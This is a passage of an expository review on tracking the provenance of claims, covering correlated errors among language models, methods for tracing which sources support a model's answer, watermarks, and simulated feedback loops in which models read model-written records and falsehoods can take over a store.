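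The following year, *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) addressed another way one piece of evidence can look like several. Knowledge Vault ran 16 extraction programs, and several might read the same page. In the paper's illustration, five programs read eight pages about Barack Obama's nationality and produced 12 readings of "USA" and 12 of "Kenya". Four of the pages actually gave the USA, two gave Kenya and two gave no nationality. Most of the wrong readings came from two unreliable programs.

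The new method estimated separately whether a page really contained a claim and whether the claim was true. The team applied it to 2.8 billion extracted facts and estimated the accuracy of 119 million pages. They checked 100 high-scoring sites by hand and found that 85 met all their criteria for trustworthiness. Most of the others failed because their facts were too trivial. But the method still assumed that pages were independent, although the team knew that some sites copied others. They described copy detection for billions of sources as an open problem.

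### Training a model to discount repetition

Language models now do much of this reading, and one prompt often contains several reports of the same fact. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can learn to count evidence roots instead of reports when the prompt gives each report's origin.

In one of their invented prompts, the question is whether a valve is open, and the prior probability that it is open is 0.65. Ava, who has made 8 correct and 2 incorrect measurements, takes a new one and reports that the valve is open. Cleo reads Ava's report and repeats it without measuring anything. The prompt describes all of this explicitly.

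The correct answer depends on each source's reliability, which is not known exactly. Before any measurements, the model should treat every reliability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After c correct and w incorrect measurements, the average reliability is (c + 1) / (c + w + 2), which is 9/12 = 0.75 for Ava. Her report therefore multiplies the odds by 3 and raises the probability from 0.65 to 0.848. Cleo's report does not change it. If Ben, whose record also gives 0.75, had taken a new measurement instead, the probability would rise to 0.944. If Ava had measured a second time, it would rise only to 0.933, because both measurements depend on how reliable Ava is.

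In general, the correct log-odds are

t = ln(π / (1 − π)) + Σ [ln B(α + y, β + n) − ln B(α + n, β + y)].

Here π is the prior probability, and the sum runs over the sources. For each source, α = c + 1, β = w + 1, and y and n are the numbers of distinct roots that indicate yes and no. B is the beta function, which comes from averaging over the possible reliabilities. The number of reports does not appear in the formula, so relays have no effect.

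Huang and colleagues trained the models on groups of closely matched prompts, using a method they call Latent Quotient Evidence Training. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

task + 4 × invariance + 2 × update + order.

The first term penalises wrong probabilities for seven versions of each prompt. The invariance term penalises any change in the model's answer when a prompt gains only relays or irrelevant observations. The update term penalises the model when a new root has the wrong effect on its answer, including when the root arrives after a series of relays. The last term penalises changes in the answer when the same reports are listed in another order. Throughout, the model's answer means its log-odds of "YES" over "NO" as the next word.

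The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, three times each on 4,000 groups of prompts. For comparison, they trained other copies with the task term alone. The table lists the comparison models' results first.

| Measure | Qwen3-4B | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Change in log-odds after eight relays (ideal 0) | 1.01 → 0.09 | 1.11 → 0.12 |
| Error in the response to new evidence (ideal 0) | 0.68 → 0.40 | 0.75 → 0.41 |
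| Slope for copied versus new evidence (ideal 1) | 0.03 → 0.78 | 0.07 → 0.77 |

Eight relays shifted the comparison models' answers by about one unit of log-odds, enough to raise a probability from 0.5 to 0.73. The new training reduced this drift by 91% for Qwen and 89% for Phi, even though each relay quoted the model's own previous answer. The slope is measured on pairs of prompts in which the same author reports the same outcome, once as a copy and once as a new measurement. It was near zero for the comparison models, which means they made almost no distinction between the two. The new training raised it to nearly 0.8, so the models had not simply learned to ignore every additional report.

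The comparison may overstate the method's benefit, because none of the seven prompt versions used for the task term contains a relay. Every additional report in the comparison models' training data brought new evidence. In a smaller test on Qwen, training with just the task and invariance terms gave a drift of 0.098, compared with 0.096 for the full method. Training on relays therefore seems to explain most of the reduction in drift. The other terms mainly reduced the error in responding to new evidence, from 0.59 to 0.41.

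Both models also learned the arithmetic less well than they learned to recognise repetition. When the prior probabilities and the sources' records took values absent from training, the error in responding to new evidence fell by only 11% for Qwen and 14% for Phi, and the probabilities they gave became slightly less accurate.

Huang and colleagues also simulated a feedback loop. In each of three rounds, the model's answer returned as a report, and then one to three simulated people repeated it. More people repeated the answer when the model was more confident. Drift fell by about 71% for Qwen and 91% for Phi. The simulated people followed a fixed formula, so the result does not show how real users would respond.

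The main limitation is that every prompt supplied the complete and correct lineage. An ordinary program that read the citations and applied the formula got all 16,800 test prompts right, apart from negligible rounding errors. A trained model would be more useful where links are missing, vague or false, but the experiment used only synthetic data and did not test such cases.

### Separate models with the same mistakes

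Two models' answers can be statistically dependent even if neither model has read the other's output. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of hundreds of models. On the Helm leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On a HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions had more options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often.

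More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for each model's developer and design. Most of the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact percentages may no longer apply. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of it. Mistakes in the benchmarks' answer keys might explain some of the trend, because good models would then agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong.

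Overlapping training data is a likely cause, although these comparisons do not establish it. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. By the reasoning used to detect copying among the bookshops, the two models almost certainly share something, but an outside observer can't tell from their answers what it is.

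Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If the three are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts reduces the error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones. Earlier research usually found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between people's errors, but correlations depend on the questions, so the figures may not be comparable. When something surprising happens, nearly all forecasters are wrong in the same direction, whether or not they share information.

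Polling many models is therefore a weak test of a claim. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority answer was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The majority could have done worse than the best model because some of the others were weak. But since the models often share wrong answers, adding more of the same kind would probably not help much.

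If five models all give 1931 as the year the bridge opened and none cites a document, the cautious choice is to assign their statements one shared token. This may discard some real support, since the models' errors are not perfectly correlated. The keeper could count a model's statement separately once it leads to a document that the other statements do not rely on.

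## Does the record of origin survive a language model?

The five models that agreed on 1931 had no documents to cite. Often a model does have documents, because a program has searched a store and put the results in the model's prompt. If the model's answer is then added to the store as a new record, the store's keeper needs to know which documents the answer is based on. The rules for joins and unions would supply the label for a database query, but no such rules exist for a model.

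### What a model call hides

A join multiplies the labels of two rows because it used only those two rows. A language model converts its whole prompt into numbers and combines them with its weights, so any sentence in the prompt, or anything the model learned in training, can affect any part of the answer. Nobody can simply read from the calculation whether "1931" came from the wiki page, the archive scan or the weights.

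Models also lack a property of positive queries, which never lose an answer when someone adds a record. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) took passages that were enough for a model to answer a question, put back other sentences from the same document and asked again. The answer stayed the same for 88% to 94% of the enlarged passages, depending on the model. So a source that is sufficient in one prompt may not be sufficient in another.

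Even a full list of what influenced an answer would not show what supports it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what AI agents do, distinguishes influence from support. For example, a false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it. The keeper of the bridge store needs to know everything a bad record influenced in order to withdraw it, and what supports a claim in order to estimate its probability.

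Some of this information exists only while the system is running. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, gives the example of an agent that asks a database how many accounts are connected to a suspicious one. The database returns the first 100 rows and reports a total of 343. If it also stores that total, a program can later confirm the answer "343" and reject "100". If it doesn't, even a very capable model cannot tell afterwards that rows were missing. Such a check covers only statements about the database. It could confirm that the store holds four records giving 1931, but not that the bridge opened that year.

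### Three ways to record the sources

Suppose a user asks a model when the bridge opened, and a program puts the wiki page (m), the archive scan (a) and the tunnel record (t) in the prompt. The model answers "1931" and cites the scan. Either the wiki page or the scan would have been enough for this answer, and the tunnel record had no effect, but the keeper doesn't know this. The correct label is therefore m + a, which has probability 0.88 if the model reads its documents without error. None of three plausible recording rules gives this label.

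| What counts as a source | Recorded sources | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Every retrieved document | m, a and t | 0.378 if all three are needed, 0.988 if any one is enough |
| Only cited documents | a | 0.6 |
| Only documents whose removal changes the answer | None | Undefined |

The first rule includes every source in the prompt, even the irrelevant tunnel record, and doesn't show how the sources combine. If the keeper withdrew the tunnel record, the bridge's date would need checking for no reason. In a store where each answer draws on twenty retrieved documents, most answers would soon appear to depend on most records.

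The second rule omits the wiki page, so a keeper tracing the effects of the original guess would miss this answer. Here the scan would still support the answer. But if the scan had been too blurred to read, and the model had taken the year from the wiki while citing the scan, the guess would look like archival evidence.

The third rule finds no source, because the model takes the date from the scan when the wiki page is removed and from the wiki page when the scan is removed. Removing one document at a time therefore can't distinguish an answer with two sufficient sources from an answer with none.

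### How often citations are incomplete

Citations are the easiest of these records to produce, since the model writes them along with its answer. To test them, Lin and colleagues gave models a question, an answer and a document with numbered sentences, and asked which sentences the answer came from. They then asked the question again using only those sentences. Averaged over five sets of 500 questions, the new answer matched the original 74% of the time with GPT-4o, 65% with GPT-4o mini and 53% with Gemini 2 Flash.

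These are old models, and newer ones may do better. A model may also have failed because it left out a heading or a name that a human reader would take for granted, even though it chose the right sentences.

Agent memories have a similar problem. An agent that works for weeks cannot keep every conversation in its prompt, so it writes short notes, sometimes with references to the passages they are based on. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) audited 400 such notes with a method they call DerivAudit. They judged each note first against its cited passages alone, then with up to 12 more passages retrieved from earlier conversations.

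Nearly 60% of the notes with inadequate citations had support elsewhere in the history, so deleting all of them would mostly remove sound notes. Between 17% and 21% of all notes still lacked support after the wider search.

Some unsupported notes combine facts that are each correct. The note "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" needs evidence that the user moved, that they have a new job, and that the job was the reason for the move. If evidence for the reason is missing, the note's label in provenance algebra would be a product with a missing factor, but a list of sources for the move and the job would still look complete.

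Liu and Zhao also tested whether models could keep unsupported notes out of memory. They used 391 notes with settled labels, 313 supported and 78 not. Showing the models more of the history helped them keep sound notes whose citations were incomplete. With Google's Gemma, the share kept rose from 58.0% to 95.5%. But the models still accepted 59% to 89% of the unsupported notes, depending on the model and the method, and for two of the three models the wider history alone increased that share.

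The reference labels also came from models. Two models assessed each note independently, and a further blind review settled their disagreements. Shared mistakes could therefore have affected the labels, but labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain a gap as large as Gemma's.

### Removing text until the answer changes

Lin and colleagues designed a system, BLIP, that avoids the main fault of the third rule by removing text cumulatively. Once the wiki page is gone, the scan becomes necessary, so the search stops there. BLIP treats the model as a sealed box and needs only to ask it questions:

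1. Divide the document into 20 blocks and rank them by how closely they resemble the question and answer.
2. Give the model the top block, then the top two, and so on, until the original answer returns. If this takes too many steps, switch to a search that repeatedly halves the range of possible cut-off points.
3. Delete sentences from the remaining text in batches of one, two, four and so on. If a deletion changes the answer, restore the batch and start again with a single sentence.
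4. Stop when the removal of any one sentence would change the answer.

On the five sets of questions, the recommended version reduced the text to 3–11% of its original length. The search took about 4 to 10 seconds and cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as asking the original question, which more than doubled the total bill. Deleting one sentence at a time from the full text of scientific papers took more than two hours and cost over 100 times as much as asking the question.

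BLIP accepts only passages that reproduce the answer, so its perfect accuracy score is less impressive than it sounds. A better test used 200 questions about tables for which the researchers knew the correct source rows. BLIP found exactly those rows for 96% to 100% of the questions, depending on the table and the difficulty. When models named the rows themselves, they were exactly right for 58% to 83%.

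A passage can reproduce an answer without justifying it. For example, the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 3, and the number 3 alone has the same average. For a question about a paper's year of publication, BLIP may return a reference to another paper from the same year. If the model's answer is wrong, BLIP will find a passage that reproduces the mistake. And if the model learned the bridge's date in training, it may answer "1931" without any documents, so even an empty text meets the definition.

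A passage that contains enough information for a model may also contain too little for a person. Eight people judged BLIP's passages from police reports, legal documents, scientific papers and financial documents, and found that 82% contained the right amount of information. In one police report, the passage named an officer under the heading "use of force" but left it unclear whether that officer had used force.

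For the bridge, BLIP would return either the wiki's sentence or the scan's, which is only one term of m + a. An extended version searches for up to five separate passages, which costs about 1.8 times as much as asking the question. It may still miss some, so if it returns only one passage, the keeper cannot conclude that the answer has no other support.

### A token for the weights

None of the three rules accounts for what the model learned in training. The following illustration, which is not an established method, adds one token, θ, to represent a particular model's weights. Whenever the model outputs a claim that no document in its prompt supports, the keeper labels the claim θ.

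The original summary then has the label θ instead of m. Suppose the same model gives 1931 in four more conversations, again without documents. Together, the five statements have the label 5θ, which reduces to θ as a true-or-false formula. If θ has the same probability as m, the date's probability stays at 0.7, whereas five separate tokens would have raised it to 0.998.

The token also covers a model that reads its own earlier output. Suppose the model in the retrieval example is the one that wrote the summary, and would have answered "1931" even without documents. Its answer then has three possible supports, namely the wiki page, the scan and its own memory. The wiki page goes back to the summary, so the label is

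θ + a + θ = 2θ + a.

As a true-or-false formula this is "θ or a". The agreement between the model's memory and the wiki page adds no support.

But a single token is too crude for unrelated claims. If the model also states from memory that a lighthouse opened in 1940, the two claims share θ, so they must both be sound or both be unsound. The chance that both are sound would be 0.7, compared with 0.49 if they were independent. Setting θ to 0 after one mistake would also remove everything else the model had stated from memory.

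The keeper can fix this by also giving each claim its own token, so that the bridge's date is labelled θ·d and the lighthouse's θ·l. If θ has probability 0.875 and d and l each have 0.8, each claim is sound with probability 0.7, and both are sound with probability 0.875 × 0.8² = 0.56. Repetitions of the bridge's date still share both tokens. If that date turns out to be a guess, the keeper can set d to 0 without affecting the lighthouse's date.

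To use θ, the keeper must be able to tell when a claim lacks support in the prompt. An easy test is to ask the question again without any documents. If the model still answers "1931", θ belongs among the possible supports. The test doesn't prove that the model relied on its memory when it had the documents.

Wang and Wu (2026), in *PAGR*, propose a stricter treatment for knowledge graphs. Every statement is either a base fact that a source attests, a fact that follows from base facts by declared rules, or a hypothesis. Anything a model proposes remains a hypothesis, whatever its confidence score, until someone supplies new evidence or a valid derivation. They prove that replacing every learned component would not change the standard for certifying a fact. But the certified facts are true only if the sources are correct and the rules valid. If the keeper accepted the wiki page as a source,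 the model's guess would become a base fact.

### Giving the model smaller decisions

Another approach is to ask the model only for small judgements and leave the rest to a database. *Evergreen* (Lee, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) does this to check summaries of large collections, such as thousands of restaurant reviews. One test claim is "All McDonald's locations have multiple complaints about poor service quality". Checking it requires counting the complaints for each of 62 restaurants, which few models could do reliably in one reading.

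Evergreen uses a model to translate the claim into a query. A model then checks each review separately for a complaint about service. The database groups the results by restaurant, counts the complaints and tests whether every restaurant has at least two. The grouping, counting and testing have known rules, so provenance can be tracked through them in the usual way.

Each judgement gets its own token, which is positive if the review meets the condition and negative if it doesn't. The negative tokens come from an extension of provenance semirings by Erich Grädel and Val Tannen. One positive token is enough to support "some reviewers enjoy the chicken salad". The label for "no review mentions vegan options" must be the product of the negative tokens of all the reviews, and a single review that mentions vegan options refutes the claim.

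Evergreen returns one minimal explanation instead of the whole polynomial, which keeps the citations short but discards the alternative explanations. If someone withdrew the one cited review about chicken salad, the keeper would have to rerun the query to find out whether another review supported the claim.

To save money, Evergreen stops as soon as the outcome is settled, and for some claims it reads only a random sample. The test used 32 claims about collections of roughly 1,200 to 3,200 reviews or customer-service conversations, and half of the claims were unsupported. With Claude Opus 4.6 making the judgements, Evergreen caught all 16 unsupported claims and wrongly rejected two of the 16 supported ones, for an F1 score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect. Checking a claim cost $5.05 on average, compared with $15.88 without the shortcuts.

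With Qwen3-VL, a much cheaper model, the score was 0.87 and the cost about $0.18. The best alternative, in which a model writes and runs its own programs, scored 0.83 at $1.29. With so few claims, the gap in score is only one or two claims, but the alternative cost about seven times as much.

The citations were less reliable with some of the cheaper models. With Opus, 94% of the cited judgements were correct, compared with 82% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The reference answers came from a majority vote of three models. One of the researchers checked 104 of the individual judgements without seeing the votes and agreed with 98.1%.

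Evergreen would not detect that several records share an origin. It would mark the claim "at least three records date the bridge to 1931" as true and could cite the summary, the wiki page and the blog post, each with its own token, although all three repeat one guess.

### Following an error through many steps

Many systems pass text through a series of model calls. For example, one model might summarise the chapters of a book, another summarise the summaries, and a third write the final answer. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents a method for finding which step introduced an unsupported claim. The method represents the process as a network in which each piece of text is a point and each link leads from an input to the text a model produced from it.

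VeriTrail splits the final answer into claims and works backwards from each. A model looks for relevant sentences in the texts that fed directly into the answer and returns their numbers, so that a program can discard any that don't exist. The model then decides whether those sentences support the claim. If they do, VeriTrail moves on to the inputs of the texts that contain them, and continues until it reaches the original sources. If they don't, it checks the inputs of every text it has just examined, in case the model missed something. After a chosen number of failures in a row, it marks the claim as unsupported. The error probably arose in the last texts that still supported the claim or, if none did, in the final answer.

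Microsoft Research's *VeriTrail* (2025) describes a final answer that attributed slow car sales in China partly to the difficulty of repairing electric-car batteries. One intermediate text linked battery problems to slow car sales, and another linked them to China's electric-car market. Neither supported the whole claim, so VeriTrail located the error in the final step. As in the note about Boston, a model had combined two supported statements into an unsupported one.

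Using GPT-4o, Metropolitansky and Larson tested the method on 734 claims from summaries of 22 books and 560 claims from answers based on 1,479 news articles. The results depend heavily on how many failures are allowed before the method stops.

| VeriTrail declares a claim unsupported after | Unsupported claims it caught (books, news) | Alarms that were correct (books, news) |
|---|---|---|
| One failure | 86.5%, 89.8% | 44.1%, 55.1% |
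| Three failures in a row | 70.8%, 55.9% | 75.6%, 84.5% |

With the first setting, more than half of VeriTrail's alarms about the books were false, and with the second it missed over 40% of the unsupported claims about the news. It was still more accurate than the alternatives. For the books with the first setting, its accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported claims averaged 84.6%, compared with 76.5% for the best alternative, which retrieved similar passages and asked a model to judge the claim.

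The cost depends on how many texts the model must read, and in one of the datasets the network had 114,368 points on average. As long as the claim still has support, VeriTrail limits the reading by following only the branches that contain evidence. It requires a system that saves every intermediate text. Metropolitansky and Larson found no existing dataset that included all of these texts, so they built two.

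VeriTrail treats the original sources as correct. If the wiki page were one of them, VeriTrail would count "1931" as fully supported. It could find the guess only if its network included the model's summary and the wiki editor's copying, which happened outside the system.

### Back into the training data

If someone could trace a remembered claim to particular training documents, the keeper could replace θ with tokens for those documents. Researchers try to trace claims this way using two main methods.

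Text matching searches the training data for passages that share wording with the model's output. A match shows that the model could have learned the statement from that passage, but not that it did. A short phrase such as "opened in 1931" may occur on thousands of pages about other buildings. The search can also miss the real source, because a sentence such as "The mayor cut the ribbon in the spring of 1931" has little in common with the summary except the year. If a thorough search finds nothing, the model may have invented the date or learned it from a passage with different wording.

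Influence estimates instead try to measure how much less likely the answer would be if developers had trained the model without a given document. The exact method is to retrain the model without the document, but repeating this for billions of documents would take far too much computation, so researchers approximate. A simple approximation compares the direction in which the document pushes the model's weights during training with the direction that would make the answer more likely. The more closely the two directions match, the higher the document's score.

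These estimates can find a source whose wording is quite different from the model's answer, but a high score doesn't show that the source supports the answer. A guess of 1931 might be influenced most by a list of bridges from the 1930s that doesn't mention this one. The method has the same weakness as removing one retrieved document at a time. If ten websites carry the same false date, leaving out any one of them changes the answer very little, so each may look unimportant.

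Both methods require access to the training data. Lin and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot get this data for OpenAI's models, and that developers often withhold it even for models with downloadable weights, such as Llama 3. The keeper of an ordinary store will therefore usually have to leave θ as it is. Even with full access, the documents may turn out to be relays, and the keeper would still have to trace them to their own roots.

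### When no record remains

If nobody recorded where a text came from, the text itself may contain clues, such as the writing style that detectors like the one in the Pew study analyse. If that detector still wrongly flags about 1% of human-written pages, as it seems to have done before ChatGPT, about one in eleven of the pages it flagged in July 2026 was written by a person. The study could not measure how much machine text the detector missed, because nobody knows who wrote each page.

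A watermark is a pattern that the developer adds deliberately. In one common design, the software uses a secret key to divide the possible next words into two halves at every step, and slightly favours one half. Someone with the key can then count the favoured words. A 200-word text without the watermark should contain about 100 of them, and would contain 130 or more by chance less than once in 50,000 times. Setting a high threshold makes false alarms very rare but misses more watermarked text. Short texts are hard to test, and a date such as "1931" can't be tested on its own because the software has no choice of wording.

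Signed metadata is a statement, attached to a file, about who or what produced the file. The producer signs it with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that nobody has altered the file or the statement since. A false match is practically impossible, but many files have no signature. Wang and colleagues found few reports of tamper-evident records among the agent systems they surveyed, so the intermediate steps of an agent's work are probably unsigned too.

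Rewriting can weaken or remove a watermark and make a detector less reliable. Copying text out of a file loses the signed metadata. A missing watermark or missing metadata is therefore not evidence that a person wrote the text.

A mark that does survive can show whether a machine or a person produced a text, but not whether the text is true. An archive can sign a scan of a document that gives the wrong year, and a watermarked summary may be correct in every detail. A watermark on the original summary would give the keeper good reason to label it θ. To estimate the probability of θ, the keeper would still have to check a sample of the model's statements against better sources.

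## What happens when a model reads back what models have written?

A model that searches for the bridge's date may find the summary, the wiki page and the blog post alongside the archive scan. Somebody may then publish its answer as another page that the next model can find. Researchers have simulated this store loop in several ways. Some loops lose variety but stay about as accurate as before, some fill up with a single falsehood, and some correct themselves.

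### Search results from a mixed web

In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) took 1,000 questions from MS MARCO, a standard collection of search queries with reference answers, and gathered ten web pages for each through Google. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, then wrote 20 more pages per question by combining some of the originals, with instructions to write like a specialist in search-engine optimisation. The researchers added these pages to the pool one at a time. Once they made up 67% of the pool, they filled 81% of the top ten places under BM25, a common formula that ranks pages by the words they share with the query. They filled 80% when a language model did the ranking.

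Accuracy hardly changed. A model that answered from BM25's results was right 68.2% of the time at the start and 67.7% at the end. With the other ranker, accuracy rose from 68.4% to 70.2%. The new pages were more reliable than the originals, with 67% agreeing with the reference answer compared with 52%. But they added no new evidence. Like the wiki page and the blog post, they were relays, so eight pages that agreed might all go back to the same two originals.

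In another test, the model wrote clickbait drafts without seeing the originals and then replaced names and numbers with plausible wrong ones. BM25 gave these pages 19% of the top ten places when they made up 67% of the pool, while the model-based ranker excluded nearly all of them. Even with BM25, accuracy fell only from 68.2% to 65.6%, because the answering model almost never cited the false pages. This is only mildly reassuring, since their style may have made them easy to spot, and a wrong year in a sober summary would be harder to notice. Neither test was a complete loop, because the model never wrote a page from its own earlier pages.

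Search systems can also favour model-written text over human-written text that says the same thing. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers, programs that find passages by comparing their meaning with the query's. Each of the 14 test collections paired human-written passages with a model's rewording of them. All five retrievers trained on examples that people had labelled as relevant leaned towards the model's version in every collection. The other eight gave mixed results.

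To test whether the labels were responsible, the team took three retrievers trained without labels and trained them further on MS MARCO's labelled examples. The preference moved towards model-written text in 34 of the 42 combinations of retriever and collection. The labelled passages tend to be more predictable, word by word, than the rest of MS MARCO, and model-written passages differ from human-written ones in the same way, so a retriever can learn to treat predictable wording as a sign of relevance. Predictability alone explains little of the retrievers' scores, with a correlation of only about −0.02 to −0.03, so other features of style probably matter too. The bias shrank when the team chose irrelevant training examples that resembled the relevant ones in style, and when it removed the style-related component from the retriever's numerical representation of each passage.

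For the bridge, such a bias could put the model's fluent summary above the archivist's terse note, even though both give 1931.

### Answers that lose their variety

*RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) fed model-written articles back to a model as sources. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers from documents that a search has found. Most of the study's 1,019 questions asked for comparisons, such as "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" In each round, a model wrote ten answers from the same set of web pages, then expanded one answer into an article that replaced one of the pages. In another version, articles replaced all the pages at once. In the most realistic version, the articles were added to a pool that the model searched.

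Druck and Smith counted the answers to a comparison question as collapsed if all ten named exactly the same things. For requests for advice, the two answers in every pair they sampled had to paraphrase each other. Answers had collapsed in about 8% of the 1,528 simulations in the first round, before the model had seen any of its own articles, and in 80% (1,216) by the last round. In the version with a searchable pool, the rate ranged from 74% to 83%, depending on the model and the type of question.

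At first, GPT-5.2 mentioned the streamer xQc in half its answers and Ninja in many of them. After five rounds, every streamer appeared in either all ten answers or none, with xQc in all ten and Ninja in none. Nine repetitions of the simulation each ended with a different set of streamers, so the outcome depends partly on chance.

A single article was often enough to start the process, because the models cited their own articles far more often than other pages. They cited 38.9% of the articles they had written, 9.4% of the original pages that a detector classed as AI-generated and 7.4% of the human-written ones. This is partly because the models' articles answered the question more directly. But among pages with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the models still cited 38.2% of their own and 13.3% of the others. The experiment can't separate the effect of style from the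 effect of agreement with the content, because an article that expands a model's answer will tend to agree with the model's next answer.

Druck and Smith work at Graphite Growth, whose prompt-tracking tool supplied some of the questions. The company presumably has a commercial interest in what chatbots cite. The set-up also makes collapse more likely than on the real web, because nobody else published anything while the loop ran.

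The study measured lost variety, not lost accuracy. It left out factual questions because each has one right answer, so users would want identical answers. But if ten answers all say the bridge opened in 1931, their agreement is good only if that date is correct.

### An agent that reads its own notes

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, tested a loop on questions with one right answer. They invented a company, Baldrix Holdings, with a financial figure of 68.91 million. A store began with ten records about the company. In the main test, nine gave a false figure with one digit changed, and one gave the true figure. At each of 150 steps, a program drew eight records at random and showed them to a model, which answered a plain question about the figure. The program then added the answer to the store as a new record. It never removed anything, and the prompt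 contained no warning about errors. Other runs used other invented topics.

The paper describes each model by its copy function, the probability that the model gives a false figure when a given share of the eight records do. The researchers counted how often this happened during the runs. The table gives the results for three of the five models they tested, from runs on 44 topics. A falsehood "took over" if more than half of the records were false at the end.

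| False records among the eight | Gemma 3 27B | Ministral 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 4% | 31% |
| 4 | 3% | 21% | 54% |
| 6 | 10% | 71% | 88% |
| 7 | 93% | 86% | 90% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Share of runs in which the falsehood took over | 68% | 82% | 100% |

Gemma usually gave the true figure even when only two of the eight records contained it. The figure can't have come from Gemma's training data, because the company doesn't exist.

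The store keeps every record, so after 150 steps its 160 records still include the one original true record and the nine original false ones. The false share must therefore be between 9/160 (0.056) and 159/160 (0.994). In general, if a store starts with one true record and now holds n records, its false share can't exceed (n − 1)/n.

Between those limits, the copy function determines which way the store tends to move. Let f be the false share of a store with n records, and g the chance that the next answer is false. A false answer raises the share by (1 − f)/(n + 1), and a true one lowers it by f/(n + 1). The average change is

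g·(1 − f)/(n + 1) − (1 − g)·f/(n + 1) = (g − f)/(n + 1).

The share of false records in the store tends to rise if the model's rate of false answers is higher than that share. In a large store where 75% of the records are false, Qwen would give a false answer about 81% of the time, averaged over all possible draws of eight records, so the share would tend to rise. Gemma would do so about 39% of the time, so the share would tend to fall. Either change then reinforces itself, because the share of false records in the store affects how many appear in the next draw, and the copy function rises steeply with that number.

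Most runs did end near one of the limits. Across 220 runs with the five models, the final false share was at most 0.306 in 39 runs and at least 0.512 in 173, with only eight in between. The average was 0.79, but only 18 runs finished within 0.1 of it. When Chen and colleagues replaced the model with a coin that came up "false" 30% of the time regardless of the records, more than a third of the runs ended in the middle. The split therefore comes from how models respond to what they read, and not just from having two figures to choose from.

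### What decides the outcome

Two of Gemma's runs show how early results can diverge. In both, seven of the first eight records were false. In one run Gemma answered with the true figure and went on to do so 148 times out of 150, while in the other it gave the false figure and never gave the true one. Whether the false share had risen or fallen after the first few steps predicted the outcome in 12 of the original 15 runs.

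The small size of the store is not enough to explain why the outcome is settled so early. One record among eleven does count for more than one among 150, but a store could still mathematically swing from either limit to the other for the first 49 steps. Chen and colleagues conclude that they have no explanation for the early outcome.

The two Gemma runs may have differed partly because they were about different invented topics, not only by chance. In a related test on nine topics, all five models ended with stores that were mostly false on the same four topics and mostly clean on the other five. One of two made-up figures may look more plausible to language models in general, whether or not it is the one the researchers called true.

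Even when only one of the ten starting records was false, the falsehood took over in 10 of Gemma's 20 runs. It took over in 14 of 20 runs when three were false, 15 of 20 when five were, and 30 of 44 when nine were. The copy function in the table can't produce the first result. A draw from a store with one false record contains at most one falsehood, and in the runs that started mostly false, Gemma repeated a lone falsehood only 3% of the time. The function probably averages over topics on which the model behaves very differently.

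A model's copy function predicts average takeover rates fairly well when it is measured on enough topics. Chen and colleagues ran the loop with each model's copy function in place of the model. When they measured the function on half of the 44 topics, the predicted takeover rates for the other half were off by about 7 or 8 percentage points. When they measured it on just three topics, the average error was 28 points, and four of the five predictions were too low.

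A true record remains in the store even after a false one takes over. In stores where 90% of the records were false, four models gave the true figure in 13% to 23% of single attempts. With eight fresh draws per question, the true figure appeared at least once for 63% to 75% of the questions. Someone who asks only once would therefore wrongly conclude that the system no longer has the information. Asking repeatedly can bring up both answers, but it doesn't show which is right.

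### Verified records, filters and source marks

Chen and colleagues tried several remedies on stores where nine in ten records were false at the start. One remedy was to add a few verified true records. Without any, the falsehood took over in 7 of 15 runs (0.47). The table shows the rates with verified records, each from 15 runs.

| Verified records | Added at the start | Spread evenly | Added at the end |
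|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| 15 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 45 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.47 |

The same 15 records more than halved the rate when they were added early but barely changed it when they were added late. Dilution explains much of this difference. Adding one true record to a store where nine of ten records are false lowers the false share from 90% to 82%, but adding it to a store where 149 of 150 are false lowers the share only from 99.3% to 98.7%. Early records also change what the model reads for the rest of the run.

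The exact rates are unreliable because all of these runs used the same three topics. On 44 other topics, the rate without verified records was 0.79 instead of 0.47. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with 45 verified records on those topics. On average, each store's final false share was 59% of the highest share possible with early records and 77% with late ones, compared with 21% and 51% on the original three topics. Early checking was still better, but it left far more falsehood than it had on the original topics.

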